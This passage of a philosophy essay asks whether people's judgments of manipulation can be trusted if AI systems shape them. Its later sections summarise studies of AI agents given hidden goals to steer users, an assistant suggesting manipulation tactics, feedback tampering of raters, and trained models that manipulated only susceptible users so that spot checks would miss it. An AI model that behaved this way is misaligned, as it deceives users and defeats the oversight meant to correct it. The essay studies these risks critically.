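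Tarsney deliberately focuses on where an influence leads rather than how it works. He also accepts calling AI systems manipulative for behavior that we wouldn't call manipulative in humans, because he thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards. The counterexamples therefore don't refute his proposal as a rule for AI systems, but they do show that whether people would endorse a choice is a different question from whether they would judge the influence behind it manipulative.

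### What the influencer would have to admit

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, start from the influencer. When someone influences others by giving them reasons, they say, he avoids manipulation if and only if two conditions hold:

- he regards the reasons he gives as suitable support for what he wants others to believe or do;
- he intends to give relevant and truthful information, and not to hide information pertinent to his intentions.

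Dowding and Oprea discuss a letter from the British tax office telling people who owed tax that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time. The letter raised the payment rate by 4.5%. Because the statement was true, they find it plausible that the letter wasn't manipulative, provided the officials thought other people's punctuality was a suitable reason to pay. The shopping assistant also tells people what others are doing, but its message fails the second condition if the people behind it know they made the buyers up.

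Many influences give people no evident reasons. A supermarket, for example, can put a product at eye level because shoppers tend to choose what they see there. Dowding and Oprea regard such influences as generally manipulative, but to very different degrees, which they propose to measure with a hypothetical disclosure test. The test is to imagine what the influencer would say if he intended to be truthful and relevant. A cafeteria might admit that it puts healthy food at eye level to encourage healthy eating, and a supermarket that it sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder.

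The test depends on how embarrassed the influencer would be to make the statement and whether the target would consider herself manipulated if she heard it. Dowding and Oprea suspect that people who agree with the influencer's reasons would not feel manipulated, while people who disagree would.

Only the second part is response-dependent, and shaped judgments can distort it. If supermarkets taught customers that selling shelf space is normal, fewer customers would feel manipulated by the admission. The measured degree of manipulation would fall even though the shelves and the reasons for arranging them stayed the same. The first part has a similar problem, because a company can get used to its own tactics and stop being embarrassed by them. Some governments seem comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies, which Dowding and Oprea mention as a related objection to the principle that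 governments should adopt only policies they would be willing to defend in public.

These problems affect only the measured degree of manipulation. Whether the supermarket manipulates its customers at all still depends on what it intends and what it discloses, so Dowding and Oprea's account is not response-dependent at its core. The account is also harder to apply to an AI system that acts without anyone's direction because, as Klenk notes, people generally think AI systems lack intentions. Tarsney designed his account to avoid that difficulty.

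### Can good conditions exclude manipulated judges?

It seems obvious that people who judge what is manipulative should not themselves be manipulated. But a theorist has to know what manipulation is before she can apply this requirement, which raises the same circularity that arose in the comparison with stuffed ballot boxes.

Wright finds a circle of this kind in morality. To judge whether a remark was culpably insensitive, a person has to know the facts, pay attention and be "a morally-suitable subject". But whether she is morally suitable is a moral question. Her judgment therefore can't determine the moral facts, because some of them must already hold for her judgment to count. Wright concludes that moral qualities differ from colors in this respect.

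The formula's circularity is a problem when people need to know which influences are manipulative in order to decide whose judgment counts. Using the word "manipulative" on both sides is not enough to cause this problem. Wright's formula for color also uses "red" on both sides, which he thinks is harmless because he isn't trying to define red in other terms.

A variation on the shopping assistant example shows the harm. Suppose the assistant changed the 70 users' minds by telling them, falsely, that nearly everyone else likes the reminders. This is the same kind of tactic as the one they are judging, since both invent facts about other people. In July, 20 of the 100 users call the original tactic manipulation, 10 have never objected to it, and 70 have had their minds changed by the assistant. Now suppose that a tactic is manipulative if and only if most unmanipulated judges call it manipulative.

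| Starting assumption | Judges who count | Judges who call the tactic manipulation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tactic is manipulative | 30 | 20 | Manipulative |
| The tactic is not manipulative | 100 | 20 | Not manipulative |

The definition supports whichever answer we start by assuming. If we assume the tactic is manipulative, the 70 users' judgments don't count, and two thirds of the remaining people agree that it is. If we assume it isn't manipulative, everyone's judgment counts, and 80% agree that it isn't. The definition therefore gives us no reason to prefer either answer.

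A theorist can break this circle by describing good conditions without mentioning manipulation. She might exclude anyone who believed a falsehood they heard about the matter. The 70 users' judgments then don't count, and the tactic is manipulative. This exclusion doesn't depend on any theory of manipulation, because false information makes judgments less reliable on almost any subject.

Influences that involve no falsehood are harder to describe. Hearing an assistant say "friendly reminder" a thousand times may dull a user's judgment, but a parent who keeps telling a child not to get her way by sulking also relies on repetition. The theorist needs a reason to count the child's later judgments but not the user's. She could exclude opinions instilled by people who profit from them, but a consumer group that raises money by exposing false messages also profits from its members' opinions. If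 her reason is that only the assistant's repetition is manipulative, her account is circular again.

Wright's treatment of intentions suggests another approach. People usually know what they intend unless they are deceiving themselves, but nobody can list all the forms self-deception might take. Wright therefore doesn't make its absence one of the conditions for good judgment. We presume people aren't deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are, such as a conflict between what they say they intend and what they do.

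A theorist could likewise presume that people's judgments about manipulation count unless she finds specific evidence against them. If a user defends the assistant's messages but is furious when her brother invents a rival buyer for his old car, the conflict between her reactions is such evidence. This presumption lets the theorist rely on most lay judgments without first having a theory of manipulation. But she would miss the assistant's influence if it had also changed how users react to their brothers, because their reactions would no longer conflict.

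## Which changes in people's views should a theory take into account?

In Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. He hides things and accuses her of moving them. The word "gaslighting" comes from the play, but it became common only much later. Merriam-Webster chose it as its word of the year for 2022.

Suppose a woman's partner often denies things he said the night before, and for years she has blamed her memory. Then she reads an article about gaslighting and starts writing down what he says. Her notes show that he did say these things, and a message he sent to a friend shows that he knows he did. She concludes that he has been manipulating her.

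Both the woman and the 70 users changed their minds because of what they were told, but only she seems to have learned something. The users stopped objecting to their shopping assistant's invented buyers after it kept praising "friendly reminders". A theorist who wants to count her new judgment but not theirs needs a way to tell the two apart.

Counting her judgment may not require changing the theory. Noggle's trickery account already implies that her partner manipulated her, because he led her to doubt a memory that was working well. People learned from the new word "gaslighting," which gave them more cases to test theories against, and a theory that got those cases wrong would have a problem. But the word's spread has also led to mistakes, since some people now use it when someone honestly remembers a conversation differently.

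### When power produces its own acceptance

A similar problem arises in politics. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that a legitimate state, unlike one that merely rules by force, offers a justification of its power to everyone over whom it claims authority. People's acceptance of the justification normally counts in its favor, but rulers can drill people into accepting it. Williams therefore proposes that acceptance doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced it. He calls this the critical theory principle.

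Williams applies the principle to people who accept that their race or gender justifies their disadvantage. He thinks it is easy to explain why advantaged people believe in this justification, and that disadvantaged people's acceptance of it is an easy case for the principle.

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle tests how people form their beliefs. It detects circular justification, in which rulers rely on their power to justify that same power. A company does much the same if it trains its customers to accept a tactic and then cites their acceptance as evidence that the tactic is fair.

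A version for manipulation would discount people's acceptance of an influence as non-manipulative if the influence, or whoever is behind it, produced that acceptance. This rules out the 70 users' new opinion. It also rules out the woman's old opinion, since her partner taught her to blame her memory. It doesn't rule out her new one, which came from an article whose author had never met him.

Williams is concerned with coercive power, and a shopping assistant doesn't coerce anyone, but the circularity doesn't depend on coercion. Aytac objects that power can produce acceptance without dominating the people who accept it. For example, citizens may accept their state's justification because its use of force against other people has become part of how they see themselves. Aytac concludes that the principle doesn't fit a theory of legitimacy based on the difference between political rule and domination.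 This objection matters less for manipulation, where the question is whether people's acceptance is good evidence. If someone finds countdown timers normal because she grew up with them in every online shop, her acceptance is weak evidence even though no shop set out to teach her that.

The principle has two limits. It removes a reason to believe that an influence is acceptable, but doesn't show that the influence is unacceptable, since people trained to accept their government may happen to have a good one. It also applies only to acceptance, so it would have to be extended to cover a company that teaches people to call a rival's honest advertising manipulative.

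Williams admits that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief in the relevant sense.

### Expectations of privacy

American courts face the same problem with surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), the government conducts a search when it invades an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable. Police then need a warrant, with a few exceptions. They don't need one if nobody could reasonably expect privacy.

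If what is reasonable depends on what people actually expect, a government could widen its own powers by lowering their expectations. The Supreme Court considered this in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), where police had recorded the numbers dialed from a robbery suspect's home. In a footnote, the majority imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The Court said that expectations conditioned by influences "alien to well-recognized Fourth Amendment freedoms" could play no meaningful role in deciding what the amendment protects. Judges would instead have to make a "normative inquiry," asking what privacy people ought to have.

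This is close to Williams's principle, but a court can tell which influences are alien to well-recognized freedoms only if it already knows what those freedoms are. That is easy for homes, but much harder for a new technique such as tracking phones. The Court itself decided that the police in *Smith* had not needed a warrant.

The law also gives some protection that doesn't depend on people's expectations. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) explains that courts recognize a second test, named after the *Jones* case, and argues that it depends on physical intrusion. If so, police who walk into a house are conducting a search whatever its residents have come to expect. A theory of manipulation could have a similar safeguard if it combined lay judgments with a criterion such as whether the influencer knowingly said something false.

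Whether a government could lower expectations by announcement is an empirical question. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) studied a related case, *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to look through the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising and widely reported. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed four samples of Americans, one before the ruling and three after it. They asked how much privacy an arrested person could expect during various searches, and whether police would need a warrant for those searches.

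| Time of survey | Participants | Expected privacy of phone (1 to 5) | Phone searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Expectations rose slightly after the ruling but had returned to their earlier level a year later. The rise occurred only among the 40% of participants who said they had heard of the ruling. Expectations about physical searches, such as opening an arrested person's backpack, didn't change significantly. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that popular expectations are stable enough for courts to rely on, and that the circularity is a myth.

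"Myth" is too strong, because the ruling in *Riley* gave people more privacy, while the government in the Court's example takes it away. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people might respond differently to a loss of privacy, but assume that they wouldn't. Some other expectations of privacy in their surveys fell over the two years. For example, agreement that police would violate reasonable expectations by remotely turning on a suspect's webcam dropped from 4.03 to 3.75. *Riley* is an unlikely cause, since it increased privacy and the fall didn't show up in the week after the decision. The surveys can't show whether people came to expect less privacy because they were better informed or just resigned.

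Kugler and Strahilevitz also can't rule out that expectations adjust over decades as people get used to what the police do. They think such an adjustment would be to the public's credit if it reflected changing realities, but that depends on who changed the realities. If the police read everyone's messages for 20 years, people would be right to predict that the police will read theirs. But the prediction would be accurate because of the practice people are supposed to be judging, so its accuracy wouldn't make the practice reasonable.

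Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, replies that the finding addresses too narrow a version of the problem. He argues that the real worry is that courts will withhold protection because people's expectations have been "improperly reduced", whether by court rulings or by something else. He suggests dropping the part of the *Katz* test that asks whether the person actually expected privacy, but someone would still have to decide which reductions are improper.

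### Changing a concept for one's own ends

Some philosophers have tried to say when a change to a concept is illegitimate. In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields argues that many people who debate a concept aren't trying to find the correct or best account of it, though writers on conceptual engineering tend to assume they are. Shields calls it conceptual domination when people use institutions to impose a view of a concept because the view serves interests that are unrelated to inquiry or hinder it.

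One of Shields's examples is a 2017 bill in the US Congress about pyramid schemes. In a pyramid scheme, participants earn mainly by recruiting others, so most of them lose money when there is nobody left to recruit. Multi-level marketing companies, which sell through networks of self-employed distributors, are often accused of being pyramid schemes, and their lobbyists helped draft the bill. It defined a pyramid scheme as a plan that pays people for recruiting rather than for sales to "ultimate users". But a separate clause counted the distributors themselves as ultimate users, so a company could sell nothing outside its own network and still not count as a pyramid scheme.

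A bill against manipulation could contain a similar trick. It might ban "covert influence on consumers" but define influence as covert only if it doesn't appear on the screen. The shopping assistant's message about other buyers does appear there, so the assistant could keep inventing buyers.

Shields lists four signs of conceptual domination:

- the speakers reason badly, for example by ignoring well-known objections;
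- they use their authority to settle the dispute;
- they avoid defending their view to others who are qualified to judge it;
- they don't disclose their interests.

For example, a marketing professor defended the bill in an opinion piece for *Forbes* without mentioning that a multi-level marketing company had paid for her earlier paper calling its business legitimate. None of the signs is conclusive, because people can reason badly in good faith and can be wrong about their own motives.

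Derek Anderson (2020) describes a related process, linguistic hijacking, in which dominant groups take over politically important words and use them in ways that strengthen their own position. His main examples are "racist" and "racism". He argues that hijacking works by changing whom people defer to about a word's meaning. If an advertising association became the authority that journalists consult on what "manipulation" means, its definition could spread even among people who had never heard an argument for it.

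Shields contrasts conceptual domination with what Teresa Marques calls "meaning perversions", which are politically or morally illegitimate changes to what words mean. People can cause these unintentionally. Shields imagines researchers who redefine "conspiracy theory" to fight misinformation, but whose definition then helps silence critics of state propaganda. Paul-Mikhail Podosky considers smaller settings, such as a conversation in which a man imposes his idea of sexual harassment on a woman. Podosky calls the mechanism "second-order gaslighting". Unlike the woman with the diary, who doubted her memory, this woman comes to doubt her concept of sexual harassment.

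These accounts disagree about what makes a change illegitimate. Shields focuses on the motive and the use of authority, Marques thinks a change can be illegitimate whatever the intentions behind it, and Anderson focuses on whose dominance the change supports. A theorist of manipulation asks a narrower question, whether the spread of a view is evidence for it. Shields's account helps most here, because lobbyists with money at stake would promote a favorable definition whether or not it was correct. Bad consequences are less relevant, since a definition can be correct and still open to abuse.

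Even so, conceptual domination doesn't show that a view is false. Shields points out that a scholar could honestly arrive at the same definition as a lobbyist. The scholar's arguments would deserve an answer, but the popularity the lobbyist bought wouldn't make them any stronger. In another paper, Shields advises philosophers who want to improve a concept to check first whether people with institutional authority regularly try to impose it. The same check makes sense before a survey of what people mean by the concept.

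### The regress

As before, a theorist seems to need a theory of manipulation before she can discount views that result from manipulation. If she tested that theory against people's judgments about cases, some of those judgments may also result from manipulation, and she would again need a theory to identify them.

A theorist needs to know whether people would have come to hold their view regardless of whether it was true. She doesn't have to show that someone *manipulated* them into it, so the regress doesn't start. A teacher who finds the same unusual answer on two neighboring exam papers can conclude that one student copied. She can then see that the second paper gives her no further reason to think the answer is right, even if she doesn't know the answer herself. Similarly, a theorist can check where a judgment came from without first deciding which influences are manipulative. She can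 ask who gains from the change in people's views, tell them what caused it, compare them with people who were not exposed to the cause, and look at older judgments.

### Who gains from the change

The company behind the shopping assistant makes money if users accept its messages, so it would praise the messages whether or not they were fair. By contrast, people who gaslight their partners gain nothing when the word "gaslighting" spreads.

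But sources with no selfish motive can also change people's concepts without giving them reasons. *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* (Kitsik 2022) discusses shaping people's concepts to improve what they notice and infer, without informing or persuading them. A consumer agency might call a design a "roach motel" in the hope that the unpleasant name will put people off. The agency's motive is good, but people's dislike of the name is no evidence that the design is manipulative.

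A selfish motive doesn't make a source wrong. A shop may profit from revealing that the other buyers shown on a rival's site don't exist, and users who believe it will have learned something true. Almost anyone who campaigns about manipulation gains something from it, if only attention. So if a source gains from changing people's views, that is a reason to investigate how they came to their new view, but not enough to discount it.

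### Whether the view survives disclosure of its cause

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams says that if someone discovers that she accepts a moral claim only because somebody's power has made her accept it, she then has no reason to go on accepting it. This suggests an experiment in which researchers tell the 70 users that the assistant praised such messages while sending them, and that its maker earns more when people believe them. Users who then change their minds back had probably been relying on the assistant's word. Dowding and Oprea also use disclosure, but they ask what an influencer would have to admit about a single influence, whereas people in this experiment would learn where their own opinion came from.

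The woman would keep her new judgment even if she learned that the magazine had run the article to sell copies, because she would still have her notes and the message to the friend.

But people can keep a judgment after disclosure for worse reasons. One user may no longer mind the messages, and another may not want to admit that a shopping assistant influenced her. In Williams's example, power is the *only* reason for the belief, but people can usually think of another reason when asked.

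Disclosure can also create the effect it is supposed to reveal. At the end of their surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants what the Court had decided in *Riley* and asked about phone searches again. Among people who hadn't heard of the case, expected privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the rise that followed the real news coverage. Kugler and Strahilevitz had expected participants to repeat what the survey had just told them, and they don't consider the result a good measure of how rulings affect the public. Users who hear that a company profits from their opinion may likewise drop it because they think they are expected to.

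As a control, researchers could tell some of the users who still object to the messages that consumer groups raise money by encouraging such objections. If users in both groups change their minds when they hear that someone profits from their opinion, their answers show how they respond to hints. If only the users who accept the messages change their minds, the researchers have better evidence that the assistant's praise was sustaining their opinion.

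### People who were not exposed

Williams's principle suggests comparing people's views with what they would have thought without the influence. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes Williams as asking whether people would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they had not been subject to force. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can look at similar people who escaped the influence.

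Kugler and Strahilevitz separated participants who had heard of *Riley* from those who hadn't. A week after the ruling, expected privacy was 3.19 in the first group and 2.88 in the second. The second figure was not significantly different from the 2.79 recorded before the decision, which suggests that the news caused the rise. But the groups also differed in other ways. Participants who had heard of the case answered 60% of the questions in a quiz about the Supreme Court correctly, compared with 48% for the others. To be sure that exposure makes the difference, researchers would have to assign it at random.

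Even a perfect experiment would only show that the exposure changed people's views, not whether it improved them. People who have read an article about gaslighting will also judge a partner's denials differently from people who haven't, and the readers will be right. Comparing people with and without the exposure is most useful for identifying judgments that need a closer look.

It also becomes impossible when an influence has reached everyone. Researchers could study people in another country, but they may have a different word for manipulation and different expectations of shops.

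### Older judgments

Judgments made before an influence began can't result from it. If Kugler and Strahilevitz had run only the survey a week after *Riley*, they would have reported 3.00 as the public's normal expectation. Their earlier survey showed that this figure was temporarily high.

However, people's views can change while the average barely does. Five days after *Riley*, the Supreme Court decided in the *Hobby Lobby* case that a company could refuse on religious grounds to include contraception in its employees' health insurance. Average support for such exemptions, measured on a five-point scale, rose from 2.62 to 2.77, which was not a statistically significant change. But Kugler and Strahilevitz estimate that support fell from 1.50 to 1.29 among the most liberal participants and rose from 3.74 to 4.17 among the most conservative. Similarly, an influence that made opinions more extreme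 on both sides of a dispute about manipulation could leave the average almost unchanged.

The wording of the question must also stay the same. Kugler and Strahilevitz found that people expected less privacy for "suspects", so they compared views over time using only answers to the original versions of their questions.

Older judgments also leave out whatever people have learned since. The woman's partner had shaped her earlier opinion of him. If researchers had surveyed people in her position before they knew about gaslighting, many might have blamed their own forgetfulness. A theorist who always preferred the older answers would accept that explanation and miss the manipulation.

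### Using the four tests together

No single test can distinguish learning from being shaped. Older judgments and comparisons with unexposed people help to establish what caused a change. The source's interest and the effect of disclosure help to establish whether that cause had anything to do with the truth. The case for discounting a new judgment is strong when the evidence suggests that the source caused the change and that its influence had nothing to do with the truth. This would be true of the 70 users' judgment if people without the assistant still objected to the messages, and if most of the 70 objected again once they knew why it had praised them. When the evidence is mixed, a theorist can give the judgment less weight and rely more on reasons she can check for herself.

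The theorist still has to judge what counts as a reason. The woman's notes are a reason to think her partner manipulated her, but the sound of the phrase "friendly reminder" isn't a reason to think the messages are fair. Someone could have distorted the theorist's judgment about this too. But scientists and juries face the same risk when they weigh evidence, and they don't need a theory of manipulation to begin.

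The tests also don't detect ordinary mistakes. A woman might accuse her brother of gaslighting because he honestly remembers their childhood differently. She may hold that view independently of anyone who profits from it, and keep it after learning where she picked up the word. Her judgment then isn't shaped, so a theorist shouldn't discount it on that ground. The theorist can still reject it after asking whether the brother believes what he says.

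## Do AI systems change people's judgments of manipulation?

The shopping assistant that taught 70 users to accept its invented buyers is a hypothetical example. Real AI systems can change what people think about politics, charities and moral dilemmas, but no published study appears to have measured whether they change people's criteria for manipulation. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to classify the same tactics before and after using an AI system for some weeks, and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't used it.

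The closest existing studies are hard to interpret because a user can fail to object to a manipulative message for two reasons. For example, if a message mentions other buyers who don't exist, she may not know this, or she may know it and think that inventing them is fair. Her criteria have changed only in the second case.

### Moral advice

Klenk cites an experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2023) as evidence that generative AI can affect moral judgments. They gave Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, along with advice from ChatGPT that argued either for or against the sacrifice. Participants tended to side with the advice they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

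Klenk thinks it is unclear whether this influence was manipulation. It also changed a verdict on one dilemma, which is different from changing a general standard. But the participants were confident that the advice had made no difference, so researchers studying people's criteria for manipulation can't just ask users whether an assistant has changed their minds.

### What a conversation can change

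*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

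In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further towards the policy than the control conversation did. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points, and 9.7 after coaching that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI system raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

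The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI system down and limited it to messages of human length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

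Participants were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). So people could firmly believe that lying to a buyer is manipulation and still not object when an assistant lies to them.

An assistant could presumably use the same abilities to argue that false messages about other buyers are harmless. Nobody knows whether it would be as persuasive about this as it is about policies. People may be easier to persuade about manipulation because few have thought about how to define it, or harder because they have strong feelings about being fooled.

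Any change might also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation is therefore unlikely to produce the lasting change that Klenk imagines. An assistant that people use every day could repeat its arguments, but these experiments didn't test that.

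### Users who trust a manipulative adviser

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied judgments more closely related to manipulation. They asked 488 people to seek advice from an AI agent secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them about the agent, labeled its manipulative replies and explained the tactics.

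Participants who didn't see the labels moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who did. The unwarned group also trusted the agent's intentions more, rating their trust that those intentions were good at 5.02 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.51 in the warned group. They also considered the agent more ethical and its advice less biased.

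Participants gave these favorable ratings mostly because they did not know the agent's instructions. When Smith and colleagues revealed the hidden aim, both groups rated the advice lower, and the unwarned group's ratings fell further on most questions. If participants had come to regard hidden steering as fair, they would have had less reason to change their ratings.

However, the unwarned group still rated the advice somewhat more favorably after both groups knew the truth. Perhaps people who have accepted advice in good faith are reluctant to give it up entirely, or perhaps the other group had heard more warnings. The questions were about the quality of the advice, so they can't show whether the groups disagreed about what manipulation is.

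DISARM itself may influence what people call manipulation. One of the 12 participants interviewed about an early version described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me" without knowing how, until the labels made it more apparent. No participant rejected a label outright. Participants may have learned to recognize manipulation, like the woman who read an article about gaslighting, or they may have accepted whatever labels the interface showed them. To find out which, researchers could put the same labels on harmless replies and see whether people objected.

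### Asking an AI about other people

AI systems can influence what people regard as manipulation by defending their own conduct, and also by answering people's questions about their partners, relatives and friends.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of them work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude told users definitively that someone they had described was "toxic," "narcissistic" or "abusive." In others, it wrote romantic messages and suggested psychological manipulation tactics, and the users appeared to send the messages word for word.

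Both kinds of conversation could plausibly affect people's criteria for manipulation. A woman who repeatedly asks an assistant whether her boyfriend's apologies are manipulative may pick up the standard behind its answers. A man who has it plan his text messages, including how many hours to wait before replying, may come to see such planning as a normal part of dating. Sharma and colleagues didn't test for either effect. Even the most common severe problem they found, a high risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

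Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had written, and one wrote "it wasn't me". These users evidently still had a standard by which the messages were wrong, but hadn't applied it before sending them.

### If manipulative messages became common

Two findings from psychology suggest how people's judgments might change if they encountered manipulative AI messages every day. Neither comes from research on AI or manipulation, so the predictions below are extrapolations.

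Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants started to call some dots blue that they had previously called purple. Similar changes occurred when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. Warning participants about the effect, or paying them to resist it, didn't prevent it.

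If the effect also works in reverse, people's concept of manipulation would narrow as manipulation became more common. A chatbot that answers a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" may seem manipulative when other chatbots just say goodbye, but harmless when most of them plead with users to stay.

If developers instead removed the most blatant tactics, people might begin to object to milder ones. Survey respondents could then complain about manipulation as often as before, even though there was less of it.

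Some evidence suggests that AI systems already avoid blatant tactics. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models hidden goals and had each hold 1,000 conversations with a simulated user. An AI judge scored the conversations for 15 tactics. It never found a model denying facts the user had stated, or insisting on a claim after the user had exposed the error. Flattery, excessive sympathy and pretended neutrality were much more common. Yue and colleagues suspect that training penalizes open denial but leaves the subtler tactics. Users might therefore become more sensitive to open denial while getting used to flattery.

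The other finding is that people's idea of a normal amount of something, such as television watching, tends to lie between what they think is average and what they think is ideal (Bear and Knobe 2017). By analogy, if more shops invented buyers, people would come to see the practice as more normal, though less normal than its frequency alone would suggest.

But people can regard a practice as normal and still call it manipulation. Osman's participants named marketing, a very common practice, as an example of manipulation more often than anything else. Growing familiarity would probably make people more tolerant of manipulation before it changed which influences they called manipulative. It would directly affect their criteria only if they thought of manipulation partly as a departure from normal ways of influencing people.

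### Ratings as a training signal

Changes in users' judgments matter more if developers use those judgments to train AI systems. Klenk discusses a proposal from *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) to discourage manipulative language by training systems on people's ratings.

They also warn of what they call feedback tampering, in which a system manipulates its raters into giving better ratings. Their definition of manipulation fits this case well because it requires the person's response to benefit the system, and a higher rating is a benefit as measured by the system's training objective.

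Klenk's objection that people have a poor record of noticing manipulation is only partly fair, because Kenton and colleagues say that their method works only if raters can avoid being manipulated while they evaluate the system. They suggest using a rater who isn't the person talking to the system.

A rater who was not in the conversation would help identify flattery and guilt trips, since they were not aimed at her. She would help less with false claims, because she may not know they are false either. If she uses the same assistant at home, it may already have influenced her criteria for manipulation.

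A change in raters' criteria could affect training, as a small calculation shows. Suppose, as before, that the message about other buyers raises coat sales among 100 hesitating shoppers from 20 to 45. Suppose also that the developer gives the assistant 4 points for every sale and deducts 2 points for every rater, out of 100, who calls the message manipulation.

| | Raters who object | Points from extra sales | Points deducted | Net effect of the message |
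|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90 | 100 | 180 | -80 |
| July | 20 | 100 | 40 | +60 |

In January, training discourages the message. In July it encourages the same message, even though the shoppers are still being fooled.

If developers reward the assistant only for how each conversation goes, training doesn't favor making users more tolerant of manipulation six months later, so the assistant won't necessarily learn to change the raters' criteria. But the company may compare several versions of the assistant and keep whichever gets the best ratings over a year. That would favor a version that happened to make users more tolerant, even if nobody planned it.

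Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned manipulative tactics that earned them better feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. The experiment doesn't show that language models can change people's standards for manipulation, because the models exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had.

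User ratings are some cause for concern too. Sharma and colleagues also examined Claude conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. But they did so less often than average when there were signs that a conversation had actually distorted their value judgments or actions.

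This suggests that the timing of a rating matters. A user may like a confident script for a difficult message when she first reads it, then regret sending it. A system trained only on her first reaction would learn to write more such scripts. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers use to predict which answers people will prefer. Although its training was meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored answers higher when they had more potential to disempower the user.

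The ratings don't show that users approve of manipulation. Much of what Sharma and colleagues counted, such as writing a message that the user asked for, isn't manipulation. People who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues point out that some users may want to defer to the assistant.

### Do raters agree?

Two recent studies suggest that people often disagree about which messages are manipulative, even when they have studied the same list of tactics. Such disagreement would make it harder to train AI systems on people's judgments of manipulation.

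Smith and colleagues originally hoped software could detect manipulation from the text of a conversation. To test this, two of them independently labeled 100 of the agent's replies. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at between 0.35 and 0.49, and an AI classifier agreed with them at between 0.01 and 0.11. They gave up on detecting manipulation from the text and took the labels from the agent's own plans, which an outside rater would not normally see.

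The researchers had much less trouble classifying what users said. After three of them refined a set of categories together, they sorted users' replies into types such as refusing a suggestion or asking for evidence, and their agreement reached 0.82 on a similar scale. Discussing the categories may account for some of this difference, but it is also easier to see that someone asked for evidence than why an agent complimented someone. Klenk argues that we can't tell from the text alone whether a message is manipulative. For example, "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary complaint.

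In the *CogManip* study, 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations for the same 15 tactics. Two annotators scored each conversation, giving each tactic up to 10 points. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. Even annotators who scored the same conversations had different scoring habits.

Yue and colleagues dealt with this by standardizing the scores, so that each annotator's had the same average and spread. The standardized human scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the AI judge's. Yue and colleagues overstate this result when they call it strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable. A correlation of this size means that one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The very low p-value they report shows that the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure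 how strong the relationship is.

Standardizing also removes some of the disagreement that matters most here. Suppose one annotator gives three conversations totals of 10, 20 and 30, and another gives them 60, 80 and 100. Their standardized scores are identical, because both put the conversations in the same order with the same relative gaps. Yet the first may think all three are nearly harmless, and the second that all three are seriously manipulative. If an AI system made everyone more tolerant to the same degree, standardized scores wouldn't show it.

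Researchers who want to detect whether AI assistants change people's judgments of manipulation should keep the original scores and have the same people judge the same conversations again later. They should also include people who haven't learned a list of tactics. Trained annotators show how well people can apply a researcher's criteria, but an assistant would change the criteria people use when they haven't been trained.

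## What can experimental philosophy show about manipulation?

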